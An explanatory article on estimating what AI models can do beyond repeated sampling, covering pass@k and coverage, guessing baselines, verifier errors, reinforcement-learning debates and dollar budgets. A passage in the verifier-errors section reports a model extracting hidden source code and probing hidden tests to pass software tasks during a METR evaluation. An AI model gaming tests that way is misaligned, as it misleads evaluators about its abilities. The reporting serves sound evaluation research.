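# Estimating what AI models can do beyond what repeated sampling has shown

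## What repeated sampling measures and what it leaves unseen

Evaluators test what an AI model can do by giving it a set of problems and marking its outputs. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, they often run every problem many times, a practice called repeated sampling. Evaluators can then measure how often the model succeeds and find successes on problems it usually fails. But the number of runs is limited, and a model that has failed a problem a hundred times may still solve it in the next thousand attempts. Someone deciding whether to release the model or rely on it may need to know how likely that is. Ecologists face a similar problem when they use a catch of butterflies to estimate how many species they have yet to catch.

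### Drawing from a distribution

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts this choice. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that at temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs produce the same output. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even, so unlikely tokens appear more often. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text. With its settings fixed, a model therefore defines a probability distribution over everything it could write, and an evaluation draws a sample from that distribution.

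A sampler is a model together with its settings, which include the prompt, the temperature, any truncation rule that discards the least likely tokens, the tools the model may use, and the scaffold, which is the software that carries an agent's commands to a computer and brings back the results. An attempt is one output from the sampler, or one complete agent run. Changing any setting makes a different sampler, sometimes with quite different results. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that one small version of Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, did best at temperature 0.2 with a single attempt and at 0.8 with a hundred, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied and only one of them has to work.

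A verifier, such as a software test suite, a proof checker, an answer key or a judge, marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The per-attempt success probability, p, is the chance that one attempt by a given sampler solves a given problem. Singh and Singh (2026) stress in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that p depends on the whole pipeline, so a new limit on output length or a new rule for extracting the answer changes p even if the model stays the same.

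### From one attempt to many

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. Suppose that attempts are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), so that no attempt affects another and all come from the same sampler. Then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the probability that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

When k = 1, pass@k equals p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If p = 0.02, a single attempt fails 98% of the time, and an evaluator who made only one would probably conclude that the model can't solve the problem. But the probability that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so pass@100 is about 87%.

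Chen and colleagues published three problems for which Codex had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The table lists the two harder problems alongside the example just given and a case where success is much rarer.

| Problem | p (pass@1) | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the odd numbers at even positions in a list | 0.17 | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| The example above | 0.02 | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
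| Decode a string whose letters rotate in groups of three | 0.005 | 4.9% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| A one-in-10,000 success | 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% |

Even 10,000 attempts miss a one-in-10,000 success more than a third of the time.

Evaluators have to take steps to meet the i.i.d. condition. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested agents on command-line tasks and started every attempt in a fresh software container, so that files left behind by one run could not affect the next. Many evaluations meet the condition only in part.

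For a benchmark, coverage is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves, and its expected value is the average of pass@k over the problems. Calculating it requires the success probability p of each problem, not just the average. If a benchmark has two problems, both with p = 0.02, expected coverage after 100 attempts is 87%. If one problem has p = 0.04 and the other p = 0, the average is still 0.02, but expected coverage is 49%, because no number of attempts solves the second problem. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that variation in p makes expected coverage lower than it would be if every problem had the average p. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), further training can even raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its coverage at 256 attempts (pass@256).

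High coverage does not imply reliability either. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, reports eight attempts by each of two models on each of 25 tasks. In one setting, a Gemini model solved 19 tasks (76%) at least once but none all eight times. A Claude Opus model solved 17 (68%) at least once, including six that it solved every time. Gemini had higher coverage, but a bank would presumably prefer Opus because it solved some tasks consistently.

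The metric goes back to *SPoC* (2019), in which Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues translated pseudocode into C++ and reported the share of programs their system got right within a budget of B trials. Their system tried candidates in order of probability rather than drawing them at random. Chen and colleagues adopted the metric under the name pass@k, applied it to random samples and provided an unbiased estimator. Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

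### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Three years later, an experiment by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), reported in *Large Language Monkeys*, made the unseen part of the distribution a pressing matter. They sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem on two sets of mathematics word problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), a set of formal proofs, and CodeContests, a set of 140 competitive programming problems. They stopped at 250 on SWE-bench Lite, where an agent repairs faults in real software, because each attempt is a whole agent run and costs more. All attempts on a problem used the same prompt and settings, and none had access to another.

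Coverage rose with more attempts in nearly every case, smoothly enough that a power law fitted most of the curves. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%. None of the eight models in the Pythia family solved any CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suggest this may be because their training data contained less code.

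It would have been hard to distinguish Gemma-2B from Pythia with a smaller evaluation. With ten attempts on each of the 140 problems, or 1,400 in total, Gemma-2B's success rate of 0.02% would produce an average of 0.28 successes. At least seven in ten such evaluations would therefore record no successes, the same result as Pythia's, even though Gemma-2B can solve about one problem in 14 when given many more attempts.

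Repeated sampling can produce a correct answer without showing which answer is correct. On MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44%, or 126 of 128 problems, with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick one answer per problem without the answer key, by majority vote or with a reward model (a second model that scores answers). The largest gain from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting gains little because a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts does not change which answer is most common.

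Better selectors have since narrowed the gap but not closed it. Suvarna and colleagues sampled 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B on each of 100 command-line tasks. A random attempt succeeded 42.0% of the time, and coverage was 85.0%. When the much stronger GLM-5.2 chose one attempt per task, 64.6% of its choices were correct. Coverage is an upper limit on the success rate a user can get from repeated attempts, and a user with a perfect verifier reaches it.

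High coverage on short-answer problems may also reflect lucky guessing. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct GSM8K answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and judged over 90% of them sound. Of the 15 that came from problems the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 were sound, one was not, and three came from a problem with a wrong answer key. This is good evidence against lucky guessing for one model on school arithmetic. It is weaker evidence for the paper's most surprising result, in which Pythia-160M's coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% to 57%, because the verifier there compared only final answers and nobody read the reasoning.

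Verifiers also make mistakes, which become obvious at 10,000 attempts. The only one of the 128 GSM8K problems that Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed in every attempt was the one with a wrong answer key. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct. On SWE-bench Lite, 34 of the 300 problems had tests that could pass the same code on one run and fail it on another, so more attempts give a wrong solution more chances to pass. Brown and colleagues ran those tests 11 times and used the majority result.

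All the models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and far stronger ones have replaced them. Extra attempts still raise the scores of some newer models considerably. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering for agents that operate a computer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game tasks on the first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in data analysis, the same model's pass@k stayed almost flat over ten attempts on yes-or-no tasks, while the pass@k of two weaker models rose towards it. The formula predicts a flat curve when nearly every p is close to 0 or 1.

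Repeated sampling does not always let an older model match a newer one. *CurveShift* (2026) reports that earlier models solved 3.8% of hard items per attempt and only 7.0% within ten attempts, while later models, which spend more computation on each attempt, solved 27.6% in one attempt.

### Three kinds of unseen outcome

An evaluation can miss a problem that the model could solve but didn't, a distinct item that it could produce but didn't, or its behaviour on a prompt that nobody tried. Estimating each of these takes different data.

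An unsolved problem is one with zero successes in n attempts. In Brown and colleagues' data, Singh and Singh count 87 of 140 CodeContests problems that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved in 10,000 attempts. Some of these may have a per-attempt success probability p of 0. Others may have p = 1/50,000, in which case they would stay unsolved that long about 82% of the time. For any positive p, pass@k approaches 1 as k grows, whereas problems with p = 0 limit coverage however many attempts are made. A model that gives every possible text some probability has no problems with p = 0, provided a correct solution fits within the output limit. But truncating the sampling distribution sets many probabilities to exactly zero, and Brown and colleagues did this on CodeContests.

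More attempts sometimes settle whether a model can solve a problem it has so far failed. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes a test of ten problems from a very hard mathematics benchmark that GPT-5 had failed in 32 runs. Each was run 100 more times, without one success. If all ten had a 1% chance of being solved on each attempt, the chance of no success in those 1,000 attempts would have been less than one in 20,000. If only one of them had that 1% chance, there would still have been a 37% chance of it going unsolved. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, however, ten additional runs of GPT-5.4, a later model, on the benchmark's hardest tier included a solution to a problem that no model had solved before.

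When a model fails every attempt at a problem, the result reflects that model and how it was sampled, and is weak evidence about the problem itself. Suvarna and colleagues report a task that Qwen3.5-9B failed in all 32 attempts and GLM-5.2 solved in 26 of 32. To forecast how many unsolved problems a model would solve with more attempts, an evaluator needs the success counts for the whole benchmark, because the number of problems solved only once or twice hints at how many others the model could solve but rarely does.

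When an evaluation counts distinct items, the model may succeed every time and the evaluation may still miss most of what it can produce. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 1,000 times to name a security flaw in a program, and it names a genuine flaw every time but only 40 different ones. Pass@1 is 100%, so pass@k is also 100% for every k. The evaluator wants to know how many further flaws the model would name in another 10,000 attempts, and how likely each attempt is to name a flaw not yet seen, a probability that statisticians call the missing mass. The useful data are the numbers of flaws that appeared once, twice and so on. If 25 of the 40 appeared only once, many more probably remain, but if each appeared at least ten times, probably few do. A pass-or-fail record leaves out these counts. It would also miss an unexpected route to a success, such as the one that Epoch AI tentatively describes,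 in which GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about.

Further attempts on the old prompts do not show what will happen on a new one, because p depends on the prompt as well as the model. Jiang and colleagues gave the same Claude model two different names in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a task. Its estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts was 98.8% under one name and 79.3% under the other. They used ten tasks with eight attempts at each, so the difference amounts to about two tasks and may be partly due to chance. But users' prompts differ from one another by much more than a name. An evaluator may test a thousand prompts before release, and users may then send millions, a few of which could bring out behaviour that none of the thousand did. Evaluators can use the probabilities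 of that behaviour on the tested prompts, especially the highest ones, to forecast it, but only if the tested prompts come from the same distribution as the ones users will send.

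## Deciding what full capability means

An evaluator who wants to know what a model could do with more attempts must first decide how many more to allow and which successes to count. The broadest target, everything the model could ever output, would not distinguish one model from another. Given unlimited attempts, any model would solve every problem whose solution fits within the output limit, unless truncated sampling excluded that solution.

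Given unlimited attempts, a program that picked tokens uniformly at random would eventually solve any problem a model can. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, although they use pass@k at large k to mark the limits of a model's reasoning. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the program would need about 10^500 attempts to write one particular solution of 100 tokens. A useful definition of full capability therefore leaves out successes that nobody could obtain in practice.

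### Attempts, thresholds and selection

To define full capability, evaluators can fix the number of attempts, require a minimum success probability, or count only the successes that a user could pick out. The choice can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose model A has a 90% chance per attempt of solving each of 60% of a benchmark's problems and never solves the rest, while model B has a 2% chance per attempt on every problem. With one attempt per problem, A solves 54% of the benchmark on average and B solves 2%, but with 100 independent attempts, A solves about 60% and B about 87%.

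| Target | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 54% | 2% |
| pass@10 | 60% | 18% |
| pass@100 | 60% | 87% |
| Share of problems with p of at least 0.5 | 60% | 0% |
| Share of problems with p of at least 0.01 | 60% | 100% |

Model B overtakes model A at 46 attempts. An evaluator who chose the number of attempts after seeing the results could therefore declare either model better.

Pass@K at a stated attempt budget K describes something a person could do and pay for, and anyone can test a forecast of it by making K attempts. K should depend on the situation the evaluator is worried about. Someone looking for a way into a computer system can usually tell whether an exploit worked and may be able to afford thousands of attempts, so a large K is appropriate. Jiang and colleagues argue for a small K in ordinary software work, where an engineer runs a coding agent once on a task and needs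 that run to succeed, and a single run may involve dozens of tool calls.

The share of problems with p above a threshold τ, a measure known as Cover@tau, does not depend on any number of attempts. With a high threshold it counts the problems that a model solves dependably. It is also closely related to pass@K. K attempts have an even chance of solving a problem when

p = 1 − 0.5^(1/K) ≈ 0.69/K,

which is about 0.007 for K = 100. A problem with ten times that probability is almost certain to yield a success within 100 attempts, and one with a tenth of it has a chance of about 7%. Pass@100 is therefore roughly a count of the problems with p above 0.007, with a blurred edge. The drawback of a sharp threshold is that two problems with nearly equal p can fall on opposite sides of it, and evaluators need many attempts to tell which side a problem is on.

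If we count only the successes that a user could pick out, model A scores higher, because its right answers win any majority vote on the problems it can solve. Model B's right answers make up only about two in 100 attempts, so they would usually lose the vote.

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) compares coverage with successful selection on 441 hard geometry problems. Doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 raised coverage from 60.32% to 68.93%, but a selector trained to choose among the candidates went only from 37.87% of problems right to 37.99%. Using a larger model to generate the attempts raised coverage at 16 attempts by 2.80 percentage points and the selector's accuracy by only 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For people who have to rely on such a selector, its accuracy is the relevant target, because coverage would overstate both how many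 problems they can get right and how much extra attempts help.

### Lucky guesses

Rare lucky guesses hardly affect pass@1, but they can dominate pass@k at large k. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, but each attempt has a 0.1% chance of reaching the right answer by luck. The chance of at least one apparent success is 9.5% in 100 attempts and 63% in 1,000. If model A guesses like this on the 40% of problems it cannot solve, its measured coverage after 1,000 attempts will be 85% instead of 60%.

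A blind guess has a 0.001 chance of being right on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that AI researchers often use as a benchmark, because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Guessing works much more often on multiple-choice questions. With four options, ten random guesses include the right one 94% of the time.

In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) examined how much of a published coverage curve could be due to guessing. They used the model attempts that Brown and colleagues had collected on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. They also listed the most frequent answers in the benchmark's training set and used the same list as guesses for every problem. The first 1,000 answers on the list included the correct one for 73% of the problems. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97% with 1,000 attempts, but ten of its attempts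 followed by 990 guesses from the list reached 91%.

To correct for this, they rescale coverage so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1:

normalised coverage = (coverage − guessing coverage) / (1 − guessing coverage).

For Llama-3-70B-Instruct this gives (0.97 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or 0.89. Every Pythia model scores below 0. The correction removes most of the support for the claim that Pythia-160M has hidden mathematical ability. Brown and colleagues needed 10,000 attempts to bring that model to 57%, while the list solves 73% of the same problems with 1,000 guesses.

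Yona and colleagues read ten responses in which Pythia-12B, the best of the models below the baseline, gave the correct final answer. They found that nine had reached it by incorrect reasoning. In one of the nine, the model wrote 10 = 4x and concluded that x = 5, which happened to be the right answer.

The list is a demanding baseline because it never repeats an answer, whereas 1,000 attempts by a model contain many duplicates. It also reflects knowledge of the training set that a blind guesser would not have. A model that scores below the list may still have some ability, but its coverage is not evidence of that. On a second benchmark, made up of factual questions, the list eventually overtook the models because some types of question have few possible answers.

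An evaluator can apply this correction to any task whose likely answers can be listed. Few people would expect a long program or a formal proof to be right by luck, so the main worry on such tasks is a verifier that accepts wrong solutions.

### Verifier errors

Unit tests check a program on a limited set of inputs, so a program can pass them and still fail on other inputs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often this happens on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, by running programs that had passed the original tests against much more extensive ones. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems they used, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong. One program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers,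 so they did not expose the fault.

Suppose that an attempt is correct with probability p, and that with probability f it is wrong but the tests accept it. Someone who keeps sampling until the tests accept a program will end up with a correct one with probability

p / (p + f),

however many attempts it takes. With p = 0.02 and f = 0.001 this is 95%. With p = 0.0001 and the same f it is 9%. More attempts make it more likely that the tests will accept something, but they do not make an accepted program more likely to be correct. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produce false positives at higher rates. Even with unlimited attempts, some of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model.

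Across a whole benchmark, a program that passes the tests is less likely to be correct the more failed attempts came before it. Suppose half the problems are easy, with an 80% chance that any one attempt is correct, and half are hard, with a 1% chance, and that the tests accept 2% of wrong programs. A program that passes on the first attempt is correct 97% of the time. If the first five attempts at a problem fail, the problem is almost certainly hard, and a program that passes on the sixth is correct only 34% of the time.

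Stroebl and colleagues worked out when a user should stop sampling programs. If a correct program gains the user 1 and a wrong one loses r, another attempt is worthwhile only while an accepted program would be correct with probability above r/(1 + r), which is 80% for r = 4. With that penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they examined, even when computation was free. With lower penalties, the best number varied widely between models because false positives became more common much faster in some than in others, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

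An evaluator can reduce the problem by rechecking successes with a stricter verifier. The most suspect successes are on problems with only one or two successes in many attempts, and there are usually few enough of these for a person to read.

AI agents can also exploit a faulty verifier by cheating. METR (2026), which independently evaluates AI models, encountered this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it put code into its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating.

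| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures measures what the model achieved by permitted means. This may understate the model's ability, because it might have managed some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts assumes that cheating is unrelated to a task's difficulty, and it left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. Counting them as successes measures the ability to get a pass by any method, which is a poor guide to skill at software engineering. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model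 was not far beyond its rivals.

Pass@k evaluations need a rule for cheating even more than single-attempt evaluations do, because one undetected exploit in k attempts is enough for a problem to count as solved.

### Base models and their trained versions

Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether pass@k at large k marks a real limit on what a model can do. The disagreement concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a method used to train many recent reasoning models. The model attempts problems, a verifier checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This improves pass@1, but it is less clear whether it lets the model solve problems it could not solve before.

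Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they used base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which had only learned to predict text. Both versions of a model received the same prompt, a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 16,384 tokens. The trained version did better with one attempt, but the base model overtook it with tens or hundreds of attempts, so their curves crossed much as those of models A and B do. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce some solutions that the base model could already reach, but leaves it unable to reach others.

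Lucky guesses might produce the same pattern, since 256 blind guesses per problem would solve 23% of AIME problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in less than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME, they found one for five of the base model's six and four of the trained model's six. Luck does not seem to explain the base model's successes on these problems, although the AIME sample is tiny.

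One reply is to count an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of reasoning are correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduces this measure, CoT-Pass@K, and argues that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning when measured this way. The stricter criterion could reverse which model scores higher. Suppose that a base model gets the right answer to a problem in 1% of attempts but reasons correctly in only 0.1%, while the trained model gets the right answer in 0.5%, always by correct reasoning. The chance of at least one right answer in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 92% for the base model and 72% for the trained one. If the reasoning must also be correct, the figures are 23% and 72%.

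Whether real base models are this lucky has to be measured. The hand checks by Yue and colleagues suggest that most problems the models rarely answer correctly have at least one sound solution, but CoT-Pass@K requires the proportion of attempts that are sound, which these checks do not give. Measuring that proportion means judging thousands of chains of reasoning, and if a model judges them, its mistakes become verifier errors of the kind described above.

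Cover@tau is another way to compare the two versions. If they resemble models A and B, the trained version scores higher at a threshold of 0.5 and the base model scores higher at 0.01. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether a 1% success rate should count as being able to solve a problem.

A further reply is that RLVR needs more time. ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, is the usual example. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, accept that longer, carefully controlled training can extend a model's range, but they also identify a reason why ordinary training gets stuck. A typical algorithm samples a group of attempts at a problem and gives each one an advantage, which determines how much the training raises or lowers its probability:

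advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards + ε),

where the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. With p = 0.001 and eight attempts in a group, this happens 99.2% of the time.

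Cai and colleagues tried to extend what a model could solve with a small amount of help from a teacher model. They first made 256 attempts per problem to see what the model could already do. They then chose ten problems that it solved only after many attempts and ten that were just beyond its reach, trained the model on the teacher's solutions, and continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was an average of 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, across five models and three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

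This is good evidence that further training can take a model past its base pass@256. The teacher's solutions bring in information from outside the model, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger teacher expands a model's range, so the result does not refute them. The size of the gain is uncertain. Two of the three benchmarks are AIME exams with 30 problems each, so one more solved problem raises an exam's score by 3.3 points, and a correct final answer may be a guess.

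The result for ordinary RLVR supports part of the original claim, because in both experiments it failed to increase coverage at large k. For anyone hoping that RLVR will create new abilities, this matters more than how much coverage was lost. The loss seems to vary with the benchmark and the training method, since an average change of −0.5 points is much smaller than the 9% gap on Minerva.

Neither experiment locates a strict boundary. With 256 attempts, a problem has an even chance of being solved at least once when p is about 0.003, so making ten times as many attempts would move the supposed boundary. The experiments do show that ordinary RLVR raises p from below that level to above it on few problems, and sometimes does the reverse. All of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and it may not hold for frontier models trained with much more reinforcement learning.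 An evaluator who wants to know what a determined user could obtain should sample both the base and RL-trained versions of a model when the base version is public.

### A budget in dollars

When each attempt is a long agent run, the target needs a limit on the cost of each attempt as well as on the number of attempts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. To solve one, an agent must prove or disprove it in Lean, a language that lets software check proofs. The checker is designed to withstand cheating, so lucky guesses and false positives have almost no effect on the results. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

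Even this score depended on how the evaluators calculated Astra's costs. OpenAI had not yet published a price for Astra, so the software used GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra also disproved a third conjecture during the run, at a true cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded that result. Including it would have raised the score to 4.4%. The agent's budget display used the same incorrect rates and showed about $140 remaining when Astra had actually spent $300. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the model might have worked differently if the display had been correct.

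They then made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent settings, and Astra solved five conjectures at least once. They published the cost of every solution, so readers can recount the successes under different cost limits. The last column is the sum of the success rates, which is the expected number of conjectures solved with one attempt at each.

| Limit per attempt | No. 74 | No. 126 | No. 1 | No. 548 | No. 571 | Expected number solved |
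|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.3 |
| $200 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1.2 |
| $300 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2.0 |
| $500 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2.6 |
| $1,400 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3.2 |

The expected score rises almost tenfold between the first row and the last. The figures are rough because the agent settings varied and a model may work differently under a tighter limit. The last row's figure is probably too low, since the failed attempts in the benchmark run stopped at about $550. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns against treating the additional results as a benchmark score. Those results also don't give a pass@k, which requires every attempt to come from the same sampler.

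Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, 172 in total, and none succeeded. This proves little about any single conjecture, because three attempts would all fail 51% of the time even if p were 0.2. The failures are more informative together, because if p were 0.02 for all 56, as it is for model B, all 172 attempts would fail only 3% of the time. But the data could not reveal conjectures with p = 0.001, and 1,000 attempts at one of them would cost $300,000 at the benchmark's limit.

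Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, which is $300 divided by the 3% success rate. That is the average for someone who tries every conjecture once and doesn't mind which ones the model solves. It doesn't predict the cost of solving a particular conjecture, because Astra solved No. 74 and No. 126 every time and may have no realistic chance of solving many of the others.

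Requiring a Lean proof further narrows what counts as success. An earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but Epoch AI reports that the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's standard library lacked. A model that found such an argument but reached its spending limit while formalising it would score zero.

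By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, with or without AI. Many solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month. At least 12 conjectures that Astra had not solved in Epoch AI's first attempts were therefore solved by other means within about two months. An evaluator cannot simply add these solutions to Astra's score, because they come from different solvers with different budgets. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions in general "a numerator without a denominator", because developers publicise successes and seldom report failures. To turn such solutions into a pass@K, an evaluator would need to know how many attempts the solver made on each conjecture, including those it never solved, and what each attempt cost.

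## Estimating pass@k from the attempts already made

For each problem, the evaluator doesn't know p, only that c of n attempts succeeded. The obvious method substitutes c/n for p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, which underestimates pass@k on average. The estimator that Chen and colleagues published avoids this bias. With one success in ten attempts and k = 5, the obvious method gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 0.41, and theirs gives 0.50.

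### Counting groups of k attempts

Ten attempts contain 252 different groups of five. Each group is a small evaluation in its own right, and the estimator is the share of groups that include at least one success. If C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b things from a, then n attempts contain C(n, k) groups of size k, of which C(n − c, k) consist entirely of failures. So

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

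For one success in ten attempts, C(9, 5) / C(10, 5) is 126/252, or 0.50, so half of the groups of five attempts include the success.

If the attempts are i.i.d., any given group of k attempts includes a success with probability pass@k. The fraction of all such groups that include a success is therefore an unbiased estimator of pass@k, even though the groups overlap. This means that if many evaluators each made n attempts at the problem, their estimates would average out to the true value.

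The obvious method amounts to drawing k of the n attempts, putting each one back before drawing the next. The same failure can then come up twice, which leaves fewer chances to draw a success. The table shows the effect for p = 0.1, where the true pass@5 is 0.41.

| Successes in 10 attempts | How often this happens | Obvious method | Unbiased estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.41 | 0.50 |
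| 2 | 19% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 4 or more | 1% | 0.92 or more | 0.98 or more |
| Average | | 0.35 | 0.41 |

With one success, c/n equals p, so the obvious method gives the right answer here. But its average is too low. As p increases, pass@5 rises steeply at first and then levels off, so the underestimate when c is too low is larger than the overestimate when c is too high. With 50 attempts the average would rise to about 0.40, so a developer could get a higher score for the same model just by making more attempts. Chen and colleagues found that some underestimation remains even when n is more than five times k.

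"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" used 200 attempts per problem for values of k up to 100. C(200, 100) has 59 digits, so the paper's code avoids calculating it. Instead, the code multiplies together the terms (1 − k/i) for every whole number i from n − c + 1 to n, which equals the ratio in the formula.

The estimator works only when k is no larger than n, since ten attempts contain no groups of 20. No unbiased estimator exists for larger k, because the expected value of anything calculated from c is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, whereas pass@k is a polynomial in p of degree k. Anyone who forecasts pass@10,000 from 100 attempts per problem therefore has to assume something about p.

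Even when k is within the limit, an unbiased estimate can be far from the true value. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give the estimate's variance on one problem for the smallest and largest k. The variance is p(1 − p)/n for k = 1 and (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n) for k = n. With p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the estimate of pass@1 has a standard deviation of one percentage point. The estimate of pass@100 has a standard deviation of 48 points, because it can only be 0% or 100% while the true value is 63%. With 200 attempts, the standard deviation for pass@100 falls to 30 points. On an easy problem, with p = 0.5 and ten attempts, the standard deviation is larger for pass@1 (16 points) than for pass@10 (3 points).

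Averaging over a benchmark reduces this noise. With 100 problems at p = 0.01, it would fall from 48 points to 4.8. Kazdan and colleagues show that on any one problem the same count c determines the estimates for every k, so an unlucky count shifts the whole curve. A pass@k curve can therefore be smooth even when the noise is large.

In a pass@k estimate, n must also be the number of attempts and c the number of attempts that succeeded. Jiang and colleagues describe a mistake in which the evaluator takes a single program, sets n to the number of tests it faced and sets c to the number it passed. A program that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000. Both programs failed, so each should be recorded as one attempt with no successes. On synthetic data, the mistake raised the average score of three simulated agents from 0.042 to 0.966. Jiang and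 colleagues say that current benchmarks make this mistake, but they demonstrate it with their own software, so it is hard to tell how common it is. They also ran a real agent once on each of five software repair tasks. It passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but completed only one task.

### When every attempt fails

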